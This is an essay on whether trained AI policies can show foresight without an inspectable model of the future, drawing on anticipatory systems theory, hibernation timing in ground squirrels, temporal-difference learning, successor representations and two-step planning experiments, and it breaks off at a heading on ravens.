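# Can a learned AI policy show foresight without an inspectable model of the future?

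## The question and the terms it needs

In biology and artificial intelligence, anticipation means acting in a way that suits events that have not happened yet. Imagine that two agents each leave home with an umbrella under a dark sky. One takes it because it predicts from the clouds that it will probably rain. The other follows a single rule, "dark sky, take umbrella", and has no representation of rain. Both stay dry, and someone who only saw them leave could not tell which one had predicted rain.

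The same puzzle comes up with trained AI systems. A network that picks chess moves or steers a robot arm often acts in ways that suit what happens many steps later. Nobody wrote the rules by which it chooses, so we can't tell from its success alone whether some part of it predicts what is coming. If some part does, researchers might be able to find it and read it to learn what the system is about to do.

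### Two definitions of anticipation

The strict definition comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's *Anticipatory Systems* (2012), written in 1979. In the wording that Riegler (2001) gives as standard in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, an anticipatory system contains "a predictive model of itself and/or of its environment" and changes its present state in line with the model's predictions. If a system's present behaviour depended on the actual future, effects would come before their causes, and Rosen thought that science had excluded anticipation for this reason. A predictive model avoids the problem because its predictions exist in the present. The forecasting agent picks up its umbrella because of a forecast it has already made, and that forecast is the cause even if the day turns out dry.

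Under a broader definition, a system anticipates if it acts appropriately for future events, whether or not it has a model of them. Hibernation is the standard example, since animals prepare for winter even if they have never lived through one. Behaviour that meets this definition is behavioural foresight. An anticipatory heuristic is a rule that produces such behaviour by responding to present cues, without computing what the future will be. A simple example is taking an umbrella when the sky is dark. Bacteria have anticipatory heuristics too. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley (2022), in *Instinct vs. Insight*, describe how *E. coli* passing through a gut meets lactose first and maltose later, and switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before reaching it. Strains that happened to have this timing outlived those without it.

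A simple heuristic can produce behaviour that looks like prediction. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) recalls an observation that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow made in 1943, that a cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. In *On strong anticipation*, Stepp and Turvey (2009) discuss a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball. The fielder could estimate the ball's speed and angle, calculate the landing point and run there. Or the fielder could watch how fast the ball's image climbs in the visual field. If the climb is speeding up, the ball will land behind the fielder; if it is slowing, the ball will land in front. A fielder who keeps moving so that the image climbs at a steady rate ends up where the ball lands, without calculating where that is. Stepp and Turvey use the physicist Daniel Dubois's slightly confusing labels for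 the two methods, calling anticipation from a model "weak" and anticipation that arises from the system's own lawful functioning "strong".

Riegler thinks the model-free kind is the basic one, partly because a creature that had to work through the implications of every possible action would never act. This is a good argument against models made of explicit logical statements, but it is weaker against learned models, which can predict a result without deriving every implication.

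The opposite approach is to count nearly everything as a model. Judith Rosen (2022), in *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory*, holds that encoded models guide all living things, and that even gills predict a watery environment. Her evidence is that behaviour goes wrong when surroundings change faster than the encoded information, much as an out-of-date satellite navigation map sends a driver onto a road that a rock slide has destroyed. But the umbrella rule goes wrong in the same way when smoke darkens the sky and the agent carries an umbrella for nothing. Such errors show that the behaviour relies on some regularity in the world, but a bare rule relies on one as much as a forecast does. If gills count as a model, then every policy that works has one, which removes the puzzle about the two agents without solving it.

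### Policies, training and models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and getting scores for the results. It has terms for stating this more exactly, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lays them out.

The state is the condition of the world at a given moment, including the parts that the agent cannot see, such as a weather front beyond the horizon. An action is what the agent does, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. The reward is a number that scores how things go: suppose that getting wet scores −10 and carrying the umbrella scores −1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action:

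p(next state | state, action)

Under a dark sky, say, leaving the umbrella leads to a soaking with probability 0.7, and taking it leads to a soaking with probability 0. Finally, a policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far, and any goal it has, to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions:

π(action | history, goal)

The policy takes the whole history as input because the agent sees only part of the state. For example, watching clouds thicken for an hour is more informative than looking at the sky once.

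The transition function describes the world, while the policy describes the agent. If a policy is only a mapping, the two umbrella agents have the same policy, because they respond to the same skies with the same actions. They differ in the machinery that computes the mapping, which in modern AI is usually a neural network.

A network takes in numbers describing the observation and passes them through layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using parameters called weights. The last layer gives a score for each action. The weights start out random. During training, the network acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. (Other policies learn to copy recorded demonstrations instead.) After many of these shifts the network acts well, and the designers typically freeze the weights. The rewards depend on what the network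 does, not on how it chooses its actions. A network that forecasts rain and a network that reacts to dark skies would earn the same reward if they acted the same way on the same mornings. The rewards alone therefore don't push training towards either one, though other factors may, such as the size of the network or which solution the algorithm finds first.

"World model" is a looser term. Zhu notes that people apply it to video generators, simulators and much else, and adopts a broad definition under which any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics can qualify. The question about foresight needs a narrower definition, in which a world model approximates the transition function and so can be used to predict what would follow from different actions. A world model is explicit if the designers built it in as a component for that purpose, and implicit if training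 produced it in a network not designed to have one.

Model-based methods use an explicit world model. The agent may consult it when choosing an action, or may practise inside it during training and then act without it. Model-free methods have no such component and adjust the policy directly from experience. Both terms describe what the designers built, so a model-free method could still produce a network with an implicit world model. Zhu remarks that effective decisions often require a policy to capture relevant aspects of its environment's dynamics implicitly. It is harder to say how often they require this, or how much of the dynamics the policy must capture.

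One use of a world model is planning, which means forming possible courses of action and choosing between them by comparing their predicted consequences. In a 1943 passage that Stepp and Turvey quote, the psychologist Kenneth Craik described how an organism with a "small scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. Look-ahead means representing particular future moves or states and using them in the present choice. It is a weaker notion than planning because it does not require comparing courses of action.

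### Looking inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. Researchers can record all of them, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

One tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. To test whether an umbrella network's activations contain information about coming rain, a researcher would record them on a thousand mornings, note whether it rained later each day, train the probe on most of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the information is decodable, meaning that an outsider can extract it, but the network itself may not use it.

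To find out whether a network uses some of its internal activity, researchers change that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching, the new activity comes from another run. For example, the researcher records some of the network's activations on a clear morning, writes them over the corresponding activations on a dark morning, and checks whether the policy now leaves the umbrella at home. If it does, the overwritten activity affects the choice. The test doesn't show what that activity represents, because "the sky is dark" and "it is going to rain" would both pass.

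### Six claims

Someone who says that a network "thinks ahead" may mean any of these:

1. Its behaviour suits the future.
2. Its internal activity carries information about the future.
3. It uses that information when it chooses.
4. It represents what would follow from different actions.
5. It compares those outcomes before it acts.
6. A person can separate out the part that does so, and read it.

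People often slide from one to the next, and a few more umbrella agents show why they should not.

Suppose an agent in a rainy town takes its umbrella every day. It stays dry, so its behaviour suits the future well enough. But its activations are the same on wet and dry mornings, so no probe could recover the weather from them. If the agent then hears the radio forecast, the forecast enters its activations and a probe can read the rain from them. The agent still does not use this information. It takes the umbrella whatever the forecast, and would do the same if the forecast were erased from its activations.

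Because dark skies tend to precede rain, a probe could be trained to predict rain from the internal activity of the agent with the dark-sky rule. If a researcher switched off the agent's internal signal for "dark", the agent would leave without its umbrella. An agent that follows only a heuristic can therefore carry information about the future and act on it. Heuristics work because present cues are informative about later events.

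A physical system can go further still. Stepp and Turvey describe two linked lasers, a transmitter whose state x depends on its own past and a receiver whose state y depends on the transmitter:

dx/dt = −αx(t) − β sin x(t − τ)

dy/dt = −αy(t) − β sin x(t)

The transmitter responds to its own signal after a delay τ, while the receiver responds to that signal at once. Shifting the transmitter's equation forward by τ gives it the same form as the receiver's, with x(t + τ) in place of y(t). Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the sine terms, so the gap between y(t) and x(t + τ) shrinks exponentially if α is positive. The receiver therefore settles into the state that the transmitter will reach a time τ later, and measurements on real lasers have shown the receiver running ahead. But the receiver has no actions to choose between, and nothing in it represents what would happen if things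 went differently.

The agent that forecasts rain falls short in the same way. It has look-ahead, because it makes a prediction and acts on it. But its prediction, "rain is coming", is the same whether or not it takes an umbrella, since its action doesn't affect the rain. To represent what would follow from each action, it would need something like "wet if I leave the umbrella, dry if I take it". It may have only a forecast and a habit of taking an umbrella when the forecast is bad.

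Even an agent with both predictions might not compare them before acting. Suppose it follows the dark-sky rule every morning and uses its predictions only in the evening, to check whether the rule needs revising. The agent has a world model but doesn't consult it when choosing what to do in the morning.

An agent that compares expected rewards would calculate that, under a dark sky, leaving the umbrella has an expected reward of 0.7 × −10 = −7 and taking it has a reward of −1, so it takes it. If the agent's arms are full and taking the umbrella now has a reward of −8, it leaves it at home. If the town puts a roof over the street, the chance of a soaking falls to zero and it leaves the umbrella again. The plain dark-sky rule would get both of these cases wrong. But a longer list of rules could include "unless your arms are full" and "unless there is a roof" and match the comparing agent again,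 so changes like these would not always distinguish a heuristic from a comparison.

Whether a person could read the comparison is a separate question. Two versions of the agent can make identical choices but implement the comparison differently. In one, the 0.7 is stored in a table, and an engineer who hears about the new roof can look it up and change it. In the other, training has spread the same calculation across thousands of weights that also handle walking and opening doors. A model is separable if someone can identify, alter or remove it separately from the rest of the policy. It is inspectable if a person can read its predictions with a method that does not itself supply them. Both definitions need some formal work to make them precise for a network.

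An inspectable world model doesn't guarantee successful foresight either. An agent can compare its options carefully and still choose badly because its model is inaccurate. Rosen meant his theory to cover any system with a predictive model, whether or not the model was good.

The question is whether the first claim, that a learned policy behaves in a way that suits the future, implies any of the others. The umbrella agents are too simple to settle this for the policies people care about. They make one choice between two actions under a handful of skies, and a few rules cover every case. A chess policy meets more positions than any list could hold, and it has to play well in positions that never came up in training.

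## How hibernating animals prepare for winter, and what carries over to AI

To hibernate, a golden-mantled ground squirrel, a small rodent of western North America, has to store a lot of fat while food is still plentiful and go underground before foraging becomes useless. A squirrel born in spring does this before it has ever seen a winter. Biologists have studied the process in laboratories for decades, and they understand its mechanisms better than those of most other behaviour that suits future conditions.

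The fat is for torpor, a state in which an animal lets its body temperature and metabolism fall. *The Temporal Organization of Daily Torpor and Hibernation* (Körtner and Geiser, 2000) reports that the metabolic rate of torpid hibernators averages 5.8% of the normal resting rate, with a body temperature usually around 6 °C. The fat would last much longer if the animal stayed torpid all winter, but every hibernator studied warms itself up every few days or weeks, for reasons nobody has settled. In Richardson's ground squirrels, these warm spells account for about 70% of the energy the animal uses over the season. Few species feed during them. A squirrel that goes underground too thin can't fatten up in January, so squirrels have to start preparing months earlier.

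### A clock that runs fast

Golden-mantled ground squirrels prepare for winter and spring breeding even without seasonal changes in temperature or day length. In one experiment, ten males caught in late summer lived for nearly two years in a laboratory with 12 hours of light every day and a constant 23 °C. Their body mass, water consumption and testis size still rose and fell with a period of about 11 months, and the squirrels went through two cycles before the experiment ended. Body mass peaked about three months before testis size, and the testes grew during the hibernation phase, reaching full size by the end of it.

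Biologists call this a circannual, or roughly yearly, rhythm. In *Mammalian circannual pacemakers*, Lincoln and Hazlerigg describe a much longer experiment on Siberian chipmunks, which spent up to 11 years in constant dim light at 4 °C. They hibernated every 10.5 months on average, each on its own schedule. An unnoticed seasonal cue in the building would probably have kept the chipmunks in step with one another, so their separate schedules are evidence against one. The rhythm also doesn't have to be learned from experience. Songbirds hand-raised away from their parents under constant day length can still show the yearly cycles of moult, weight and migratory restlessness typical of their species.

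It is less clear what keeps the time. Lincoln and Hazlerigg hypothesize that groups of cells in the brain, the pituitary gland and other tissues go through months-long cycles of division, growth and death.

An 11-month clock would be a poor guide on its own, since it gains a month every year. Day length corrects it. Light reaching the eye affects the brain's 24-hour clock, which makes the pineal gland release the hormone melatonin only at night. Longer nights produce longer pulses of melatonin, and tissue in the brain and pituitary responds to their length. *Are Hibernators Toast?* (Dausmann and Cooper, 2025) explains that selection would have favoured this cue because day length follows essentially the same course every year, while temperature does not.

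If melatonin only sets the clock, an animal without a pineal gland should keep its rhythm but drift out of step with the calendar. *Photic Entrainment Of Circannual Rhythms In Goldenmantled Ground Squirrels* (Hiebert Burch, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) followed females for three years under lighting that copied natural changes in day length. Squirrels with and without the gland both had cycles of body mass and fertility, but only those with the gland kept to 365 days. In the second and third years, the body-mass cycles of squirrels without the gland were significantly shorter than a year and varied more from animal to animal.

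The effect is slow to appear. In another experiment, researchers removed the gland from golden-mantled ground squirrels about a month before the animals would normally have emerged in spring. The squirrels finished that winter and went through the next summer normally. They began the following hibernation on time, but their bouts of torpor did not lengthen as they should have, and they stopped hibernating about six weeks early. Lincoln and Hazlerigg call the effect of the operation on ground squirrels "marginal". That is a fair description of its effect on whether the rhythm survives, but it seems too mild for the effect on timing, because an animal whose cycle is 30 days short will be a month early after one year and three months early after three.

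Some animals can time their yearly cycles by day length without melatonin from the pineal gland. *Photoperiod can entrain circannual rhythms in pinealectomized European hamsters* (2013) reports an experiment that compressed a year's changes in day length into six months. A large majority of the hamsters without a pineal gland still followed the compressed schedule.

Temperature also affects when animals fatten and hibernate. When researchers moved golden-mantled ground squirrels from a warm room to one at 3 °C for about two and a half months, starting late in their hibernation phase, the squirrels reached their next peak weight about six weeks late. According to Körtner and Geiser, cold in autumn has the opposite effect, speeding up fattening and bringing hibernation forward.

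### Where the prediction lies

A squirrel that begins to fatten in August is responding to its internal clock, whose state depends on the day lengths it has already experienced. This mechanism doesn't calculate when the snow will come. Its timing fits winter because of natural selection. Animals whose inherited timing left them thin when the cold arrived tended to die or leave fewer young, so timing that suited the winters of their day was passed on more often. The squirrel's apparent foresight comes from genes that survived past winters, and it is reliable only while new winters resemble the old ones.

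An invented example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a squirrel begins to fatten when the days shorten to the length they have on day 220 of the year, in early August. Fattening takes 40 days, so the squirrel is ready on day 260. Winter arrives on day 280 on average, and its arrival date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 days. The squirrel is therefore ready two standard deviations before the average date. If Z is a standard normal variable, the chance of being ready in time is:

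P(winter arrives after day 260) = P(Z > (260 − 280)/10) = P(Z > −2) ≈ 0.977

The rule works in 97.7% of years. Now put the squirrel in a higher valley at the same latitude, where the days have the same lengths but winter arrives on day 250 on average, with the same spread:

P(winter arrives after day 260) = P(Z > (260 − 250)/10) = P(Z > 1) ≈ 0.159

The squirrel behaves exactly as it did before, and is now ready in 15.9% of years.

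An agent that models winter's arrival would work backwards from the expected date. To keep the same margin of two standard deviations, it must be ready by day 230, so it must start by day 190, in early July. This restores its chance of being ready in time to 97.7%. But the agent needs to find out that winter comes earlier up there, perhaps from the altitude. If it still expected winter on day 280, it would start on day 220 and do as badly as the squirrel.

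Selection can produce the same starting date without any modelling. Suppose that squirrels that aren't ready for winter always die, and that a few in the higher valley happen to inherit an earlier starting date of day 190. If each winter's date is independent of the last, the chance of surviving two winters in a row is 0.159², or about 2.5%, for late starters and 0.977², or about 95%, for early starters. After two years, probably only early starters will be left, and they will fatten when a forecaster would. But a forecaster could have changed its date when it learned about the new valley, whereas selection needed some squirrels to have inherited the earlier date already and many others to die.

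Real squirrels are less rigid than this. Williams, Barnes and colleagues (2014), in *Phenology of hibernation and reproduction in ground squirrels*, note that within a species, hibernation timing varies with altitude and latitude, and suggest that much of the variation comes from flexible physiology. Dausmann and Cooper mention yellow-bellied marmots whose emergence shifted 38 days earlier over 23 years as springs warmed. A squirrel moved uphill might well fatten sooner because the air is colder. But it would still be responding to a present cue, which helps only if cold air and an early winter go together in the new place as they did in the old one.

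### An early spring in Winnipeg

A heatwave in March 2012 disrupted this sort of timing in wild Richardson's ground squirrels on the grounds of a zoo in Winnipeg. Males normally emerge from hibernation first and finish getting ready to breed before the females appear. *Extreme climate event promotes phenological mismatch between sexes in hibernating ground squirrels* (Kucheravy, Waterman and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2007 and 2014 the first female appeared 14 days after the first male on average. In 2012, when temperatures from 10 to 25 March were about 13 °C above the five-year average, the gap was three days, because the females emerged early while the males emerged at about their usual date.

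Of the 29 males that the researchers examined that spring, 17 had no moving sperm, compared with none of 24 in 2010 and 3 of 20 in 2014. This is probably because males follow their internal clock more strictly, while females respond more to conditions outside. Both ways of timing work in a typical spring, but in this unusual one they left many males unready to breed when the females were.

Even so, the population wasn't measurably harmed. The researchers counted 238 young in 2012, close to the average for the years with counts. Female Richardson's ground squirrels mate with several males, and enough males were fertile. Because this was one heatwave at one site, it is better evidence of how a timing rule can fail than of how much harm such failures usually do.

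The evidence of harm is clearer in snowshoe hares, whose coats turn white for winter and brown again in spring. *Global climate change and invariable photoperiods* explains that day length triggers the moult, so a hare can be white on bare ground when the snow comes late or melts early. In *High fitness costs of climate change-induced camouflage mismatch*, Zimova, Mills and Nowak (2016) tracked hares with radio collars and found that those whose coats did not match the ground had weekly survival rates up to 7% lower. In *Snowshoe hares display limited phenotypic plasticity to mismatch in seasonal camouflage*, Zimova, Mills and colleagues (2014) studied nearly 200 hares in Montana. They found that the hares adjusted their spring moult only slightly to snow conditions, and saw no sign that mismatched hares behaved differently.

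### Bacteria, a ball and a robot

Much simpler organisms also have inherited timing. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which switches on its maltose genes when it meets lactose, also responds to warmth in a way that suits a later change. Entering a mammal's gut brings warmth first and a shortage of oxygen soon after. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie found in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (2008) that warming alone shifts the activity of many genes in the direction that suits low oxygen. When they grew the bacteria in conditions that broke the usual pairing, the two responses quickly became decoupled over the generations. As in the invented valley, the correction came from selection among many organisms.

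The baseball fielder from Stepp and Turvey's discussion relies on a regularity too, but can correct mistakes within seconds. A little algebra shows why holding the ball's climb steady leads to the right place. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball leaves the bat and reaches the glove at the same height. If it is in the air for a time T, its height at time t is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is v, it still has v(T − t) to travel. A fielder standing at the landing point therefore sees it at an angle θ above the horizontal, where:

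tan θ = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt / 2v

The factor T − t cancels, so tan θ grows at a constant rate. The fielder's rule depends on constant gravity, much as the squirrel's depends on winter coming at its usual time, but gravity varies far less than the timing of winter.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines on this principle. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligent behaviour, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. His robots had layers of simple behaviours connected directly to their sensors, with no internal map to update or plan on. One layer kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. If somebody moved a chair, the robot would sense it in its new position.

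This works as long as the animal can sense the relevant part of the world. A fielder can watch the ball, but a squirrel in August can't sense January's conditions. Hibernation in the mountain pygmy possum, a small Australian marsupial, depends mainly on the weather and food it finds, with little sign of a strong yearly clock. Körtner and Geiser describe possums that hibernated inside buildings near ski resorts and stopped in early winter, when tourists arrived, heated the lodges and unintentionally fed them. But even these possums must fatten before food runs short. The triggers for this are largely unknown, according to Körtner and Geiser, but any trigger must act before the possums can sense the shortage.

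### Is the clock a small model of the year?

One could object that the squirrel does have a model, because its clock has an internal state that corresponds to the time of year. That state keeps advancing when the squirrel has no outside cues, and day length corrects it when the squirrel can observe it. A ship's navigator does much the same when estimating the ship's position from speed and heading and correcting the estimate at each landmark, and most people would call that a model of the ship's movement. Some theorists have tried to prove that any good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, and a yearly clock looks like a natural example.

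I think much of this has to be granted.

The clock is a better candidate for a model than gills are, because its state can change and the squirrel's behaviour follows that state. Cold in spring sets the clock back, for example, so the squirrel next fattens later. In terms of the six claims, the squirrel's behaviour suits the future, its body carries information about the future, and it uses that information. Part of the system is also separable, since researchers can remove the pineal gland and the squirrel still cycles, but no longer in time with the calendar year.

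The fourth claim is where it stops. Where a transition function has p(next state | state, action), the clock offers something closer to this:

p(next time of year | present time of year)

The squirrel's internal clock cannot represent the squirrel's actions, so the squirrel could not use it to compare fattening with not fattening.

The clock also doesn't count as a model of winter because it tracks the date. In the invented example, the squirrel in the higher valley starves even though its clock is still accurate. Selection in the old valley fixed the date at which the squirrel starts fattening. That date is wrong for the higher valley, and the squirrel cannot revise it.

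### How far training resembles selection

Training a network is like natural selection in that a network's rewards depend only on what it does, just as a squirrel's survival depends on being fat in time, whatever made it fatten. Training can therefore produce something like the squirrel's rule. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to head for its charger when its battery falls to 20%, in a building where the charger is never more than two minutes away. This looks prudent, but in a much larger building the robot would run out of power in the aisles. If its designers had frozen its weights, it would keep doing so until they retrained it.

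Training is a far more directed search than natural selection. Selection acts on variants that arise by chance, according to how many offspring each one leaves. A typical training algorithm calculates how to change every weight, often using rewards for particular stretches of behaviour.

A bigger difference is in what the process produces. The squirrel's clock takes in a few cues and governs one yearly schedule. A trained network computes afresh on every input, using a procedure that training stored in its weights, and that procedure could include making a prediction. So the network could be predicting when it acts, even if training put the foresight there. Evolution, similarly, produced the hibernation clock but also humans, who plan, and other animals whose ability to plan researchers still test and debate.

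Networks may also face far more varied tasks than a squirrel in one valley. Suppose, extending the invented example, that an agent has to cope with valleys at many altitudes, and that winter arrives six days earlier for every 100 metres above the first valley. Suppose too that fattening takes longer in some places than others. A list of starting dates for 20 altitudes and 20 fattening times would need 400 entries, and would be no help at an altitude that wasn't on it. If h is the height in metres above the first valley and F is the number of days that fattening takes, a short formula covers every case:

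starting day = 260 − 0.06h − F

In the first valley, with h = 0 and F = 40, this calculation gives day 220. At 500 metres it gives day 190, the date the forecasting agent chose. A network trained across many valleys might well learn a general calculation like this, because variety favours it over a list of fixed responses.

Such a network could predict winter's average date, 280 − 0.06h, and then subtract the fattening time and a 20-day margin. But it could also add up the three terms of the formula directly, without calculating the date of winter at any step. Both versions would choose the same day in every valley, including valleys that weren't in their training. Chess has no known formula this short, so a network that plays well in unfamiliar positions must be computing something more elaborate, but its good play alone doesn't show whether it computes future positions.

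## How learned values store foresight without simulating the future

A program could play a board game well without computing any future positions if it had learned how positions like the present one tend to turn out. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 learned judgements of this sort. It compared the scores it had given each pair of successive positions and used the difference to adjust the earlier score. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gave the first formal theory of such methods.

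Sutton's example is a forecaster who every day estimates the chance of rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. With temporal-difference learning, the forecaster treats Tuesday's forecast as the better one and raises the prediction for days like Monday right away, without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday.

### Passing a reward back to an earlier choice

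Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 from one step away and 8.1 from two steps away. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the stored value of the state the agent is leaving, s′ is the state it reaches, r is the reward it collects on that step, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. The agent doesn't need a transition function to calculate this difference, because it observes s′ when it gets there.

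Imagine a small maze. From the start, S, going left leads through A to C, where the agent collects a reward of 10 and the run ends. Going right leads through B to D, where the reward is 5. The agent stores a value for each place and for each direction at S. All of them start at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent goes left several times:

| After run | Going left at S | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
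| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, the reward raises only the value of C, to 5. On the second, the agent moves from A to C, so A's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The reward first affects the value of going left from S on the third run. After enough runs in both directions, the stored values at S settle at 8.1 for left and 4.05 for right, and the agent goes left.

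The agent makes this choice by comparing two numbers. The 8.1 comes from the reward at C but contains no information about C. A guaranteed reward of 9 one step away would produce the same number, and so would a 50% chance of 20 two steps away.

Chess has too many positions to list their values in a table, so a network computes the value from the position, and the update changes the network's weights. This also changes the values of similar positions, including some that never appeared in training. The network could therefore favour a strong move in a new position because of how similar positions turned out in training.

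### Storing visits instead of rewards

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a way of storing more about the future than its total reward. The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all future times, and E means the average over the ways things could go if the agent keeps to its present policy. The agent stores the reward at each state separately and multiplies to get the value:

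V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

In the maze, going left gives 0.9 expected visits to A, 0.81 to C and none to B or D. The value of going left is therefore 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before. The agent can also learn the expected visits with the temporal-difference update, by counting visits to a place instead of rewards.

An agent with a successor representation stores the fact that going left tends to end at C, but not the route or the timing, since 0.81 could mean a certain visit in two steps or a 90% chance of a visit in one. A full model would store "left leads to A" and "A leads to C" as separate facts, which a planner would combine when choosing. This difference matters when part of the maze changes.

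### Changing the maze

Suppose three agents have learned the maze. One stores values, one uses a successor representation, and one plans with a full model. None of them uses replay, which means learning again from remembered steps between runs.

Someone now puts each agent directly at C, where it finds that the reward is gone. The agent with stored values lowers the value of C to zero. But it has not travelled from S to A or from A to C since the change, so its stored value for going left is still 8.1. The successor representation gives 0.81 × 0 = 0 for left and 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 for right. The planner gets the same result by following each path to its end.

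In a separate test, the rewards stay the same, but A now leads to D and B to C. The agents learn this by starting from A and from B, without returning to S. The successor representation then correctly predicts visits from A and B, but its predictions from S still reflect the old maze. Only the planner combines the old fact that going right from S leads to B with the new fact that B leads to C.

| Agent | Values at S with the reward at C gone | Values at S after A and B swap |
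|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Left 8.1, right 4.05: goes left | Left 8.1, right 4.05: goes left |
| Successor representation | Left 0, right 4.05: goes right | Left 8.1, right 4.05: goes left |
| Planner | Left 0, right 4.05: goes right | Left 4.05, right 8.1: goes right |

Replay would make these results harder to interpret. If the agent with stored values replayed its memory of moving from A to C and then its memory of moving from S to A, the loss at C would lower the stored value of going left without another trip. The agent could then pass the test while still choosing by comparing two stored numbers.

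### Revaluation tests on people and animals

Psychologists use a version of the missing-reward test called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food. Away from the levers, the experimenters make it ill after it eats one of the foods. They then let it press the levers again but give it no food, so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. An animal that connects each lever with its food should avoid the lever for the food that made it ill. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, note that animals generally do this at first, but may keep pressing both levers after long training under some conditions.

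In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested people with both kinds of change. In their first experiment, 58 people played twenty games. In each game, they saw two sequences of three pictures that led to different rewards, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw the sequences again from the middle picture onwards. In some games the rewards had been swapped, and in others the final pictures had been. Finally, they said again which starting picture they preferred.

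People changed their preferences both when the rewards changed and when the pictures were swapped, but more when the rewards changed. Stored values without replay would produce no change in either case, pure planning would produce equal changes in both, and a successor representation alone would produce a change only when the rewards changed. A mixture of planning and successor representation fitted the results better than any of these. People also took longer to answer after the pictures were swapped, which is consistent with planning.

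A simpler explanation to rule out is that people plan but learn new sequences more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes such a planner among its simulated alternatives. Momennejad and colleagues found that participants learned the changed rewards no sooner than the changed sequences, which is some evidence against this explanation.

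The two-step task uses hundreds of choices to test whether a person plans. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the usual form, in which a person first chooses between two options, say left and right. Left leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while right usually leads to blue. Each screen then offers two more options, whose chances of giving a reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

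Suppose someone goes left, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. An agent that stores a value for each option would go left again, because left led to a win. A planner would go right, because right is more likely to lead back to blue. Researchers therefore check whether people repeat their choice less often after a win that followed a rare transition.

### Habits that look like planning

Planning brings almost no advantage in this version of the task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won 55.7% of the time and an agent with stored values won 55.8%. Random choices would win 50%. Animals often don't use a demanding strategy that gains them so little. Akam and colleagues therefore looked at a simpler version with larger differences between the odds. Left leads to red 80% of the time, and there is no second choice. One screen pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and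 these odds swap every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won 64.9% of the time and the agent with stored values won 59.4%.

But this version makes it easier to mistake other agents for planners. Even the agent with stored values seemed to take rare transitions into account, although its update ignored them. Wins after common transitions tend to happen when the agent has chosen the better side, which it probably already strongly prefers because of earlier trials. It then repeats the choice because of that preference. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the false sign of planning disappears when the analysis includes a term for repeating correct choices.

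That correction misses a different habit, in which the agent uses the last result as a cue. It goes left after a win on red or a loss on blue, and right after a win on blue or a loss on red. An agent can learn these four responses from rewards alone. If it goes left, lands on blue and wins, it then goes right, as a planner would. Researchers can detect this habit by checking whether earlier trials also affect the agent's choices, because under this habit only the most recent trial does.

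A better habit keeps a running estimate of which screen is paying out. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% estimate that it is red. A win on red raises the estimate to:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The 1 in 50 chance that the screens have just swapped lowers the probability for red to 0.788, and another win on red raises it to about 0.94. The agent goes left when red is more likely to be paying out and right when blue is. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way.

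Like the ground squirrel with its yearly clock, this agent tracks the present condition of the world and has a fixed response to it. Akam and colleagues call the agent's estimate of that condition a form of world model, but it does not meet the narrower definition, since nothing in the agent represents left as leading to red. If left began to lead to blue, the agent would still go left whenever red was being rewarded. For this reason, Akam and colleagues suggest reversing the transitions during the task. A planner that keeps learning where each option leads could adjust to the reversal, while a habit would need a more complicated set of conditions and responses.

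Akam and colleagues could tell the planner from the habit by fitting models to 100,000 simulated trials, but a person typically does about 200. The researchers still think most human results are probably safe, because experimenters explain the task in advance and people don't have long to develop the habit. Animals train for much longer. *Lasting dynamic effects of the psychedelic 2,5-dimethoxy-4-iodoamphetamine ((±)-DOI) on cognitive flexibility*, for instance, describes 82 mice trained on a two-step task with fixed transitions and reversing rewards, the arrangement that makes these habits work.

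### Do ravens plan?

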